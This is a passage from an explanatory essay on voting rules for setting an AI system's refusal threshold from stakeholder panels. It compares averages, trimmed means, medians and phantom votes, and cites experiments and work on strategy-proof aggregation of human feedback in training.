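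Take a scale from 0 to 1 and *n* members with equal weight. Let *S* be the total of everyone else's reports divided by *n*, which is what the average would be if the remaining member reported 0. That member's best report depends on how *S* compares with the member's peak *t*:

- If *S* is above *t*, report 0.
- If *t* is above *S* by no more than 1/*n*, report *n* × (*t* − *S*), which makes the average exactly *t*.
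- If *t* is above *S* by more than 1/*n*, report 1.

The app developer's 0.839 comes from the middle line, with *S* = 0.0322 and *t* = 0.20.

In equilibrium, every member whose peak is above the outcome reports 1, because otherwise they would raise their report. Similarly, every member whose peak is below the outcome reports 0. If *k* of the *n* members have peaks above the outcome and nobody's peak is exactly on it, the average is therefore *k*/*n*. As the outcome rises, *k* never increases, so exactly one outcome equals the average of the reports it leads to. Sometimes that outcome is a member's peak, in which case that member may report something between 0 and 1, while everyone else still reports 0 or 1.

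On the threshold scale, the app developer ends up reporting 1 and the other four panel members report 0. The average is 0.20, which is the app developer's peak and the most lenient threshold anyone on the panel wanted. If the app developer had wanted 0.50, the outcome would still have been 0.20, because one member in five can't raise the average any further when the other four report 0.

Renault and Trannoy show that this outcome is always the median of the *n* peaks and *n* − 1 evenly spaced phantom votes:

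outcome = median(*t*₁, …, *tₙ*, 1/*n*, 2/*n*, …, (*n* − 1)/*n*).

With five members, the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Sorting them together with the panel's peaks gives 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, **0.20**, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, and the fifth of the nine is 0.20. The phantoms come from the averaging rule, not from anyone's choice, because each is the average when one to four members report 1 and the rest report 0.

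The same reasoning works for ratios, because a stakeholder with a single peak among thresholds also has one among ratios. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the phantoms are at 200, 400, 600 and 800. The nine figures in order are 4, 9, 19, 99, **200**, 400, 600, 800 and 999, so the outcome is the median, 200, which is a threshold of about 0.005. No member wanted that ratio. The biosecurity group reports 1,000 and everyone else reports 0, and these reports average 200. The honest average was 226, so exaggeration changes little here, but only because the biosecurity group's honest report was already near the top of the scale. The members' preferences are the same as before, but the threshold is one-fortieth of what it was when they averaged thresholds.

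The ends of the scale matter as much as the choice of scale. A form that accepts ratios up to 5,000 lets the biosecurity group report 4,995 and get the outcome it wants, 999, while a form that stops at 100 leads to an outcome of 40. On the threshold scale, a slider that stops at 0.5 halves the outcome, from 0.20 to 0.10. Renault and Trannoy include a limit of this kind in their model because Spain and Italy cap the share of income tax that taxpayers can direct to a church. A cap restrains exaggeration, but it also gives whoever sets it a lot of influence over the threshold.

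Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, extends the result to the geometric mean and any other rule that treats people alike, can reach every outcome on the scale, and responds smoothly to each report, with a higher report always raising the outcome. Each phantom is the outcome the rule would produce if some number of members reported the top of the scale and the rest reported the bottom. For the geometric mean on a scale from 1 to 1,000, the phantoms are at about 4, 16, 63 and 251, and the panel's outcome is 19. Extending the scale to 1,000,000 raises the outcome to 99.

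Yamamura finds it reassuring that even a manipulable rule leads strategic voters to the result of some generalized median rule. A designer who likes that result could instead adopt the generalized median directly, choose the phantoms deliberately, and let people report their real peaks.

In a large consultation, the equilibrium threshold is approximately the point where the share of people who want a higher threshold equals the threshold itself. If 15% of users want a threshold above 0.15, the outcome is about 0.15, however strict the other 85% are. Renault and Trannoy later calculated that in a large population the outcome can differ from the honest average by at most 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the largest difference arising when the honest average is in the middle of the scale. When the honest average is below 0.25 or above 0.75, the distortion can exceed the distance between the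 average and the median, because people who want something near the middle of the scale are then all on one side of the average and have the most power to move it. The honest average for a refusal threshold is likely to be below 0.25, since most people want a threshold well below that. In the five-member panel, the distortion is 0.128, nearly six times the 0.022 between the honest average and the median.

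### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

A common remedy is the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme reports at each end and averages the rest. Figure skating uses it, and so did LIBOR, once the main benchmark for lending between banks. It is meant to discourage people from submitting extreme figures, since the rule would discard them.

But discarding one report affects which others count. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, point out that when a judge's score is discarded as the highest, the second-highest score stays in the average. With honest reports, the panel's trimmed average is (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3, or 0.053. The app developer can't raise this average, because the rule already discards its 0.20, but the teachers' group can. If the teachers' group reports 1 instead of 0.10, the rule discards the 1 and counts the app developer's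 0.20, so the average rises to 0.087, closer to the teachers' peak. The app developer's report now counts, so it can bring the average to exactly 0.20 by reporting 0.54. The stricter members then have an incentive to report 0.

Louis and colleagues worked out where this ends. Ordinary equilibrium is no guide, because if all five members report the same figure, the rule discards any single change and nobody can move the outcome. Any threshold at all could survive in this way. They therefore look for sets of reports from which no group of members, acting together, could make all of its members better off. These all lead to the same outcome, which is again a median of peaks and phantom votes. If the rule discards *w* reports at each end, phantom number *j* (from 1 to *n* − 1) is at

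(*j* − *w*)/(*n* − 2*w*),

with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Unless the trimming is so severe that only the middle report remains, every member whose peak differs from the outcome reports 0 or 1.

For five members and one discarded report at each end, the phantoms are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On the threshold scale, the app developer reports 1, the three strictest members report 0, and the teachers' group reports 0.30. The rule drops the 1 and one 0, then averages 0, 0 and 0.30 to get 0.10, the threshold the teachers wanted. If the panel instead applies the rule to ratios on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the health agency gets the outcome it wants, a ratio of 99. The next table gives all the results as thresholds.

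| Rule | Thresholds, honest | Thresholds, strategic | Ratios up to 1,000, honest | Ratios up to 1,000, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.072 | 0.20 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Trimmed average | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Trimming helps by moving the strategic outcome closer to the median, and Louis and colleagues prove that more trimming never moves it further away. But panel members still have a reason to exaggerate, and the scale still makes a tenfold difference to the panel's threshold.

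### How far people exaggerate in practice

To test whether real people behave like this, Louis and colleagues ran an experiment with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. Groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a different ideal number and earned 100 points minus the distance between that ideal and the group's result. Students could see each other's ideals and watch the votes change until time ran out, and the software shuffled the groups after each of 80 rounds. The group's result was the plain mean of the votes for one third of the students, the mean without the highest and lowest votes for another third, and the median for the rest.

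| Rule | Average distance of result from median member's ideal | Average distance of result from predicted equilibrium | Average distance of votes from voters' own ideals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.95 | 4.63 | 20.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 13.26 | 6.30 | 19.53 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 12.54 |

Trimming hardly made people more honest. Their votes were about 20 points from their ideals under both the trimmed and untrimmed means, a difference that was not statistically significant between the two. Most of these votes were at one end of the scale. Under the median, the middle member of each group voted within 3 points of their ideal on average, while the members with the highest and lowest ideals were about 19 points off, perhaps because their votes rarely mattered. The researchers chose sets of ideals for which the rules should give different results, so the gaps would be smaller in groups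 whose middle member is near the centre of the scale. A panel choosing a refusal threshold is unlikely to be such a group. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), reaches the same conclusion about exaggeration but adds that trimming promotes efficiency.

Where the equilibrium and honest predictions differed, the student group's result was roughly a blend of the two, with 77% of the weight on the equilibrium. If the panel's thresholds followed the same blend, averaging would produce about 0.17, which is still more lenient than four of the five members want.

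In an earlier experiment, reported in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) assigned participants preferences over the quantity of a public good and adopted the mean of their votes. Renault and Trannoy report that the experiment found no strong misrepresentation, and that its result also fell between what honest and strategic voting would have produced. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite the same experiment as consistent with extreme voting. Both descriptions can be right if many participants exaggerated their preferences without voting at the end of the scale.

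Exaggeration doesn't seem to require much knowledge of the other voters. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, had 168 students vote on a scale from 0 to 20 and averaged the votes. Among students who knew how the voters' ideals were spread, 44.4% of votes were at the strategic extreme and 8.9% were honest. The proportions were almost the same among those who didn't know, so keeping reports confidential is unlikely to make averaging safe. Experience made strategic voting more common, which matters for a panel that revises its ratios regularly. Strategic voting was also more common among people whose ideals were far from the centre of the scale (58% of votes, against 23% near the centre).

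In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory study, groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Under the mean rule, participants voted for the extremes mainly when it was easy to work out which extreme would help them, which suggests that people need to see the best strategy before they use it. On a single scale, this is nearly always easy, because a member who expects the result to be too strict can report a more lenient threshold than they want.

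Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, let students at a German university divide real money between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden, and found much less strategic voting than laboratory studies had. Companies and campaign groups with a professional interest in the result may vote more strategically. French firms, for example, pay a training tax that they can divide among any number of schools and colleges, which works like a weighted average of votes. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. This fits the theory, although convenience or loyalty could explain it too.

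The best evidence for trimming comes from freestyle skiing. Krumer and colleagues examined 29,383 judges' scores from halfpipe competitions, which used a plain average of five scores until the 2018/19 season and then began to drop the highest and lowest of six or seven. Before the change, on a 100-point scale, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards, the gaps were −0.10 and 0.21, and were mostly no longer statistically significant. A season later, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for outlying scores, which may have contributed, though the spread of scores didn't narrow.

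The more important difference between ski judges and stakeholders is probably that other people can check a judge's score. The judges are all supposed to be measuring the same performance, so a judge who gives a poor run 95 is visibly wrong. The published results also show whose scores the rule discarded, and a judge who is often far from the others could lose future work. If a biosecurity group reports a cost ratio of 4,864, it can say that this is how bad it thinks a harmful answer would be, and nobody can check whether it really thinks so.

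## Taking the median, and why exaggeration does not pay

Nobody can check a reported cost ratio, so it helps to use a rule under which a false report brings no benefit. The median is such a rule when preferences are single-peaked. The panel's ratios are 4, 9, 19, 99 and 999. The median is 19, the civil-liberties group's figure, so the refusal threshold is 0.05, and the system answers the toxin question that scores 0.03.

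The choice of scale no longer matters. Converting ratios into thresholds reverses their order and taking logarithms preserves it, but the same member stays in the middle. If the form asks how bad a mistaken refusal is compared with a harmful answer, the middle reply is 1/19, which again means a threshold of 0.05. Averages of the same five views ranged from 0.0044 to 0.072, depending on the scale. The limits on what members can enter also matter much less. A form that stops at 100 turns the biosecurity group's 999 into 100 but leaves the median at 19, and only a cap below 19 would change the result.

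How far someone exaggerates doesn't matter either. When the panel averaged ratios, the biosecurity group could get its 999 by reporting 4,864. Under the median, the result is still 19 whether it reports 4,864 or a million, because its honest report was already above the middle. The app developer can't lower the 19 by reporting 0, because its honest report was already below the middle.

### The proof

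Suppose for now that the number of stakeholders is odd. Fix the thresholds reported by all but one of them, honestly or not, and let *M* be the median when the remaining stakeholder honestly reports a peak of *t*.

- If *t* is below *M*, any other report up to *M* leaves the median at *M*. A report above *M* either leaves it there or raises it. Raising it moves the result further from *t*, which a stakeholder with single-peaked preferences likes less.
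- If *t* equals *M*, the stakeholder already has its favourite threshold.
- If *t* is above *M*, any other report of *M* or more leaves the median at *M*. A report below *M* either leaves it there or lowers it, which again moves the result further from *t*.

So no report does better than *t*, whatever the others say, and the rule is strategy-proof.

On the panel, the health agency and the biosecurity group are in the first case, the civil-liberties group is in the second, and the teachers' group and the app developer are in the third. The table gives the range of thresholds each could produce by changing only its own report.

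| Panel member | Peak | Thresholds it can bring about | Result of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developer | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Teachers' group | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Civil-liberties group | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Health agency | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Biosecurity group | 0.001 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 |

A member's range, which economists call its menu, runs between the two middle reports of the other four members. For the health agency, the other reports are 0.001, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so it can get any threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. It would like 0.01, and reporting that honestly gives it 0.05, the closest threshold it can get.

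### Panels with an even number of members

If the teachers' group withdraws, the remaining thresholds are 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and there are two middle reports. Statisticians usually average them, which gives 0.03. But then the civil-liberties group can report 0.09 instead of 0.05 and bring the average to exactly 0.05, its peak. The health agency can likewise lower the result from 0.03 to 0.0255 by reporting 0.001 instead of 0.01. The result again depends on the scale, since averaging the two middle ratios, 19 and 99, gives 59, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.017 instead of 0.03.

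The remedy is a rule that always takes the stricter of the two middle reports, or one that always takes the more lenient. Elkind and colleagues point out that taking the report at any fixed position in the order is strategy-proof, by the same argument as for the median. "Stricter" is better wording for the rule than "lower", because a lower ratio means a higher threshold. The panel has to choose the rule before the reports come in. Here the choice makes the difference between 0.01 and 0.05, so anyone who made it after seeing the reports would in effect be casting an extra vote.

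Another solution is to add phantom votes. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) uses *n* − 1 of them for *n* reports, so the total is always odd and has a single median.

### Majorities and coalitions

The median threshold would also beat any alternative in a majority vote. Suppose someone proposes raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. The civil-liberties group, the health agency and the biosecurity group all have peaks at or below 0.05, so they oppose the change. If someone proposes lowering it to 0.01 instead, the civil-liberties group, the teachers and the app developer oppose it. The same two majorities defeat every other proposal. The economist Duncan Black published this result, known as the median voter theorem, in 1948.

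As Elkind and colleagues explain, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority preferences can't form a cycle in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. The order in which a chair put proposals to the vote would therefore make no difference, provided that 0.05 was among them and people voted honestly. With an even number of voters, every threshold from one middle peak to the other is unbeaten, but some votes end in ties. Without the teachers' group, the panel would split two against two between 0.01 and 0.05.

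For an AI developer, the majority property may be as useful as the proof about misreporting. A stakeholder who dislikes a threshold of 0.05 can't name another that most of the panel would prefer. This gives the threshold a modest legitimacy, but only within the panel.

Members can't gain by misreporting together either. Three of the five reports are at or below 0.05, so a coalition can raise the median above 0.05 only if at least one of those three members reports a threshold above 0.05. But each of them has a peak at or below 0.05 and would be worse off with the increase, so none has a reason to join unless the others offer something in return. The teachers and the app developer can both report a threshold of 1 and the result will still be 0.05. The same reasoning applies to a coalition that wants a lower threshold. Elkind and colleagues credit the economist Hervé Moulin with proving in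 1980 that, when preferences are single-peaked, any rule that individuals can't manipulate can't be manipulated by groups either.

### Where the guarantee stops

An extreme report affects the median as much as any other report on the same side of it. The biosecurity group's 999 has the same effect on the panel's result as a report of 20 would. A wildly false report still counts as a full vote, so it can change the result. If the biosecurity group's real ratio were 5, honest reports would give a median of 9, and a false report of 999 would raise it to 19. That makes the group worse off, so a group that cares only about the threshold won't do it. A group that wants to look tough to its supporters might, but the proof assumes that no group has such motives.

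Honesty is also only weakly dominant, which means that no other report ever does better but many do equally well. If the other reports stay the same, the threshold is 0.05 for any report from the health agency between 0 and 0.05. The agency may therefore exaggerate out of habit or for emphasis without changing the threshold. A developer shouldn't treat reports far from the median as good evidence of what those stakeholders want, or reuse them for another purpose, such as setting a separate threshold for medical questions.

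Exaggeration can still backfire if the other reports differ from what a member expected. Suppose the health agency's honest threshold is 0.01 but it reports 0.0001, and the other four reports are 0.001, 0.002, 0.10 and 0.20. The median is then 0.002, whereas an honest report would have made it 0.01. A member who is unsure what the others will report therefore has a positive reason to be honest.

Puppe and Rollmann discuss a drawback of the median. A panel can get stuck on a result that no member wants. Suppose all five members copy a ratio of 5,000 from an industry guideline, though each would prefer 999. This is an equilibrium, because no member can change the result alone while the other four reports keep the median at 5,000. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because each member can always move an average. The danger seems remote where members have thought about their own ratios, but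 it is a good reason not to send out a form with a suggested figure already filled in.

### Whether people report honestly

Puppe and Rollmann also tested a version of the median in their laboratory study of budget votes. Half of the 24 groups used the mean to divide 100 units of money among three projects. The others used a normalized median, which takes the median proposal for each project and scales the three medians so that they add up to 100. Each participant had an ideal division and earned more the closer the group came to it.

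The scaling step keeps this rule from being fully strategy-proof. In one set of ideals, a participant wanted a division of 20, 20 and 60. With honest votes, the three medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By voting for 35, 35 and 30, the participant could have lowered the third median to 30. The medians would then have scaled up to exactly 20, 20 and 60, but no participant in that position found this strategy.

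Even so, few people voted honestly. Under the normalized median, 19% of votes matched the voter's ideal exactly, compared with 6% under the mean, and the share fell over the rounds. Matching three numbers exactly is a strict test, but 19% is still far from general honesty. Most of the false votes were still reasonable. About 60% of all votes under the median were best responses if everyone else was honest, and for most participants an honest vote was only one of several best responses. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others.

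People were more honest when they had the deciding vote. When participants knew each other's ideals, 42% of votes from those in the deciding position were honest, compared with 19% from the rest. The Cypriot experiment on trimmed means found the same pattern under the plain median. Puppe and Rollmann add that in Block's earlier experiment on a single scale, people without a deciding vote also often misreported when honesty would have served them equally well.

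The group results were better than one would expect from the honesty figures. Participants earned an average of 39.3 points per round under the normalized median and 33.3 under the mean, although the researchers had chosen ideals for which the main predicted equilibrium was the same under both rules. When participants knew each other's ideals, 89% of results under the median and 65% under the mean were efficient, meaning no other division would have made someone better off without making anyone worse off. The bad equilibria in which everyone names the same division seemed to have no effect on the results.

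This is fairly reassuring about a refusal panel's threshold, but less so about the individual reports. Members who exaggerate in the direction they already lean do not move the median. But members who think their report won't count may name a figure carelessly, and that figure may turn out to be the median. It would help to tell every member that the rule may adopt their report.

### Why people may not see that honesty is best

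A rule can be strategy-proof without the people using it realising this. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. Whenever a person has to choose, the worst possible result of acting honestly must be at least as good as the best possible result of doing anything else. A person can then see that honesty is best without working out what the others might do. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) applies this standard to voting.

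The median fails this test. If the app developer honestly reports 0.20, the worst case is that the other four all report 0 and the system refuses everything. If it reports 0.15 instead, the best case is that the other four all report 0.20 and it gets its peak. Comparing these two cases is misleading because the other members' reports differ between them, but people do reason this way and might conclude that 0.15 is worth a try. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that the median still fails if members are asked one at a time, in any order and over any number of steps.

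Among rules that adopt the report at a fixed position in the order, only those that adopt the lowest or highest report can make honesty obvious in Li's sense. The panel could adopt the lowest threshold by starting at 0 and raising the threshold slowly until any member says stop. A member who keeps quiet below its peak risks only that someone else will stop at a threshold at least as good for it as the present one, so waiting is obviously right. But the result would be the biosecurity group's 0.001. The other efficient rules that make honesty obvious are variations on dictatorship, in which one member chooses freely within a central range and needs the consent of others to go outside it. Making honesty obvious therefore means giving up most of what makes the median attractive.

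Li's standard may be too strict, or may measure only part of the difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, points out that it classifies chess as simple for White if White has a winning strategy. Zhang suggests that people can also find the best choice by comparing neighbouring options. Zhang's examples are auctions and matching systems, but the idea applies easily to the median too. Suppose the health agency is choosing between reporting 0.02 and 0.03 on a form with steps of 0.01. The two reports lead to different results only when the other members' reports put both thresholds on the agency's menu, and then the agency gets whichever one it reported. It prefers 0.02, so that is the better report. Making the same comparison at every step leads the agency down to its peak of 0.01.

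Most of the evidence that such comparisons help comes from auctions. In an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that Zhang reviews, bidders submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price clock determine the result. Showing the clock didn't change the rules or make honesty obvious in Li's sense, but it closed about half of the gap in honest bidding between a sealed auction and a live one. Learning from feedback may explain some of the gain.

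The most directly relevant test changed only the wording of the instructions. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) had people vote in groups of three under a plain median on a single scale. One hundred participants read the usual description, in which the middle of the three votes wins. Another hundred read a "menu" description, which said that the other two votes and everything between them were "obtainable", and that the obtainable candidate closest to their own vote would win. The two descriptions always give the same result, but 70% of votes were honest with the usual description and 80% with the menu description. People who understood the rule were much more likely to vote honestly if they had read the menu description, but not if they had read the usual one.

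These rates are far higher than in the budget study, probably because a single scale with three voters is much easier to think about. The change of wording added a modest 10 points, but it made no difference in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In a later experiment, reported in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) taught people a method for matching applicants to places. Many learned to calculate its results without grasping that honesty was in their interest. A menu-style explanation of that fact worked best, although the average effect on behaviour was also small.

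A refusal panel can easily use the menu description. For five members, the instructions could read: "We will set your report aside and find the two middle reports among the other four. The threshold will be the point between those two that is closest to your own report." The developer could also show members a few made-up sets of reports and let them try different answers before they submit their real ones.

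### Medians in AI training

Several researchers have proposed medians for a related problem, training a model on feedback from people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs those people would rate highly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate a response at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The first person thinks the average, 5, is too high and reports 0 instead, which lowers the average to 4. The median is 6 either way. The paper calls the median strategy-proof here as long as each person only wants the result to be close to their own rating.

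According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), the current standard training method combines disagreeing raters roughly as a Borda count does, scoring each output by its average rank rather than taking a median. Raters who understand this can influence the model through the labels and comparisons they supply. An and Du list resistance to realistic coalitions among the unsolved problems for learned voting rules.

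*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about how the finished model behaves. In one example, outputs have two features, and each of two raters values a different one. Output A has half a unit of each feature, while output B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, a method that maximises total benefit chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other rater likes it, the method chooses B, which is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. The paper shows that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

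Their alternative, a "pessimistic median", estimates how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature separately. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. The method is approximately strategy-proof, because the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks as the amount of feedback grows, provided the feedback covers the full range of possible behaviours. The proof also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently. The remaining incentive to misreport comes from estimation error, which a refusal panel avoids if members state their ratios directly. Some of that incentive could return if the developer infers the ratios from a few comparisons.

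The same paper proves that, without extra assumptions, any strategy-proof method for *k* raters may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, so with five raters four-fifths of the benefit could be lost. Because raters may rank the possible behaviours in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and a strategy-proof method must either always follow one rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater does badly when everyone else disagrees with that rater, and choosing between two fixed options does badly when both are nearly worthless to everybody.

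A single refusal threshold falls outside this setting because single-peaked preferences rule out most rankings. This restriction lets the median avoid both unattractive alternatives. The median doesn't always follow the same member, since any of the five could be in the middle, and it can select any threshold on the scale. The proof of the 1/*k* bound therefore doesn't apply to the panel. The total benefit could still be low if the members on one side of the median care far more about the result than those on the other.

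## Adding phantom votes to make the rule stricter, more lenient or slower to move

The plain median treats strict and lenient members equally, and it moves whenever the middle report moves. A developer may instead think that loosening a biology filter should take more than a bare majority, or that users would suffer if the threshold shifted with every new round of reports. It can build such preferences into the rule by adding phantom votes, without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

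The teachers' group and the health agency used the smallest example of such a rule when they adopted the lower of their two thresholds. Their rule is a median with one phantom vote at 0, because the median of 0.10, 0.01 and 0 is 0.01. A phantom at 1 would give the higher threshold. A phantom at 0.05 would give 0.05 whenever one party's threshold was below 0.05 and the other's was above it.

The proof that no voter can gain by misreporting under the median also applies when phantoms are added, because it holds all reports but one fixed, and a phantom is a report that is always fixed.

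### Moulin's theorem

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that rules of this kind are the only ones with certain attractive properties. Suppose that *n* people have single-peaked preferences along a known line and that any single-peaked ranking is possible. A rule is then anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof if and only if there are *n* − 1 fixed phantoms such that

outcome = median(report₁, …, reportₙ, phantom₁, …, phantomₙ₋₁).

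A rule is anonymous if its outcome doesn't depend on who submitted which report. With single-peaked preferences, a rule is efficient if its outcome always lies between the lowest and highest peaks. Four phantoms can't push the panel's outcome outside that range. The outcome is the fifth of nine figures, and any five of those figures include at least one real report, so there is always a real report at or below the outcome and another at or above it.

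Elkind and colleagues explain that if the designer drops efficiency but still uses only the reported peaks, the theorem allows *n* + 1 phantoms. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) states this version with phantoms that may lie at plus or minus infinity. The efficient rules are the special case with one phantom at each end, which cancel out. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi point out in *Optimal Voting Rules* (2016) that the number of phantoms can't be *n*, because the total number of votes and phantoms would be even and there might be no single middle.

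The reason no other rules qualify is less obvious. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, explain it by considering what happens when a report moves away from the outcome. Suppose a member reports a ratio of 9 and the outcome is 19. If lowering the report to 2 lowered the outcome, some member with a peak of 9 would gain by reporting 2. If it raised the outcome, a member with a peak of 2 would gain by reporting 9. Under a strategy-proof rule, the outcome therefore stays at 19. The same argument applies to reports above the outcome, so any report on either side can move to that end of the scale without changing the outcome.

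A rule's outcomes when each person reports one of the two extremes therefore determine its outcomes in every other case. If the rule is anonymous, the outcome at the extremes depends only on how many people choose each end, so there are *n* + 1 possible cases. The outcomes in those cases are the phantoms. An efficient rule must give people what they want when they all report the same extreme, so two of the phantoms must be at the ends, and the designer can place the other *n* − 1.

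The theorem's uniqueness claim depends on how varied people's preferences can be. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, show that generalized medians with jumps are also strategy-proof if everyone likes two options equally when they are equally far from the peak. Stakeholders who reason by expected cost don't have such symmetric preferences, because how they compare thresholds on opposite sides of the peak depends on the mix of requests.

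These stakeholders, too, can hold only some of the single-peaked rankings. Each ranks thresholds by the number of harmless requests refused plus *r* times the number of harmful requests answered, preferring lower totals, and this total is linear in *r*. Gershkov and colleagues study this kind of preference and find that, with the menu pruned as Saporiti's result requires, the efficient rules are still the medians with *n* − 1 phantoms. The theorem also holds for a short list of permitted thresholds, because Weymark (2011), in *A Unified Approach to Strategy-Proofness for Single-Peaked Preferences*, proves versions of it for any subset of the number line.

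### Strict and lenient phantoms

The simplest phantom votes are at the ends of the scale. A strict phantom is a vote for the highest possible ratio, and a lenient phantom is a vote for 0. The panel's ratios are 4, 9, 19, 99 and 999, and the table shows the result of adding each of the five possible combinations of four such phantoms.

| Strict phantoms | Lenient phantoms | Ratio adopted | Threshold | Members needed to tighten | Members needed to loosen |
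|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 999 | 0.001 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 19 | 0.05 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns are probably the best way to explain phantoms to newcomers. With three strict phantoms and one lenient one, any two members who want a ratio of at least 99 can secure it, whatever the other three report. Four members must agree to lower it below that level. The two numbers always add up to six, so a rule that makes tightening easier makes loosening harder to the same degree.

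This lets a developer err on the side of caution openly, whereas Anthropic has not disclosed its weighting for Fable 5. A panel could announce that any two of its five members can insist on a stricter threshold. The system would then refuse the toxin question that scores 0.03, which it answers under the plain median. The rule in the top row of the table is much stricter, because the strictest member alone sets the threshold.

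### A default that is slow to move

Phantoms in the middle of the scale make the threshold harder to change. Suppose the current ratio is 30, which gives a threshold of about 0.032, and the designer puts two phantoms there and one at each end of the scale. The nine figures in order are 0, 4, 9, 19, **30**, 30, 99, 999 and the top of the scale. The median is 30, so the ratio doesn't change.

To raise the ratio above 30, at least five of the nine figures must be above 30. The strict phantom is one of them, so four members must be as well. Lowering the ratio also takes four members. If the civil-liberties group went from 19 to 50, three members would be above 30 and the ratio would stay at 30. If the teachers' group then went from 9 to 40, the ratio would rise to 40, the lowest figure among the four members above 30.

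A member still can't gain by exaggerating. If the other original reports and the phantoms stay the same, the health agency can move the ratio anywhere from 19 to 30 by changing its report. Its honest report of 99 yields 30, the closest it can get to what it wants.

With all four phantoms at 30, the ratio would change only if all five members wanted to move it in the same direction. Gershkov and colleagues give an example with three options in which a rule like this does best. Everyone likes their favourite a little more than their second choice but strongly dislikes their last choice, and nobody ranks the middle option last. A fixed-majority rule will sometimes choose one of the outer options and badly hurt those at the other end. A rule that chooses an outer option only if everyone agrees avoids this.

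A slow rule can overrule a majority whose members all report the same ratio. If three members report 19 and the others report 99 and 999, the two phantoms at 30 keep the ratio at 30. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, notes that the plain median is the only phantom rule that always adopts an option when more than half the voters rank it first. A default therefore needs its own justification, such as evidence that frequent changes confuse users. The fact that a developer happened to start with a ratio of 30 is a weak justification.

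Gershkov and colleagues describe a related arrangement in Nebraska, where the legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority. Larger increases of up to 5% require a three-quarters majority, and anything beyond that requires a referendum. The panel could get a similar effect with phantoms at 10, 30, 30 and 100. Four members could then move the ratio anywhere from 10 to 100, but all five would have to agree to move it outside that range.

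They also show that a committee can carry out any of these efficient rules as a series of votes, without mentioning phantoms. The panel starts with the most lenient ratio and moves up, voting at each step on whether to stop. Stopping requires *n* votes minus the number of phantoms at or below the current ratio. With two phantoms at 30 and one at each end, stopping takes four votes at any ratio below 30 and two at 30. One member wants to stop at 4, two at 9 and three at 19, so the panel continues to 30 and stops there.

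In this procedure, a member does best by voting honestly as long as the others are consistent, meaning that once they vote to stop, they keep voting to stop. Honest voting by everyone remains an equilibrium even if the chair announces how each person voted at earlier steps. A small panel that meets in person may find the series of votes easier to trust than a formula, but a written form is more practical for a large consultation.

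### Legal floors and ceilings

With *n* − 1 phantoms, the panel can still adopt any ratio that all its members want, which a regulator may not allow. If the law requires a ratio between 10 and 500 (a threshold between about 0.002 and 0.091), the designer can put three phantoms at 10 and three at 500. Together with the five reports, that makes eleven figures, and the rule adopts the median, which is the sixth in order.

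The panel's reports again produce 19:

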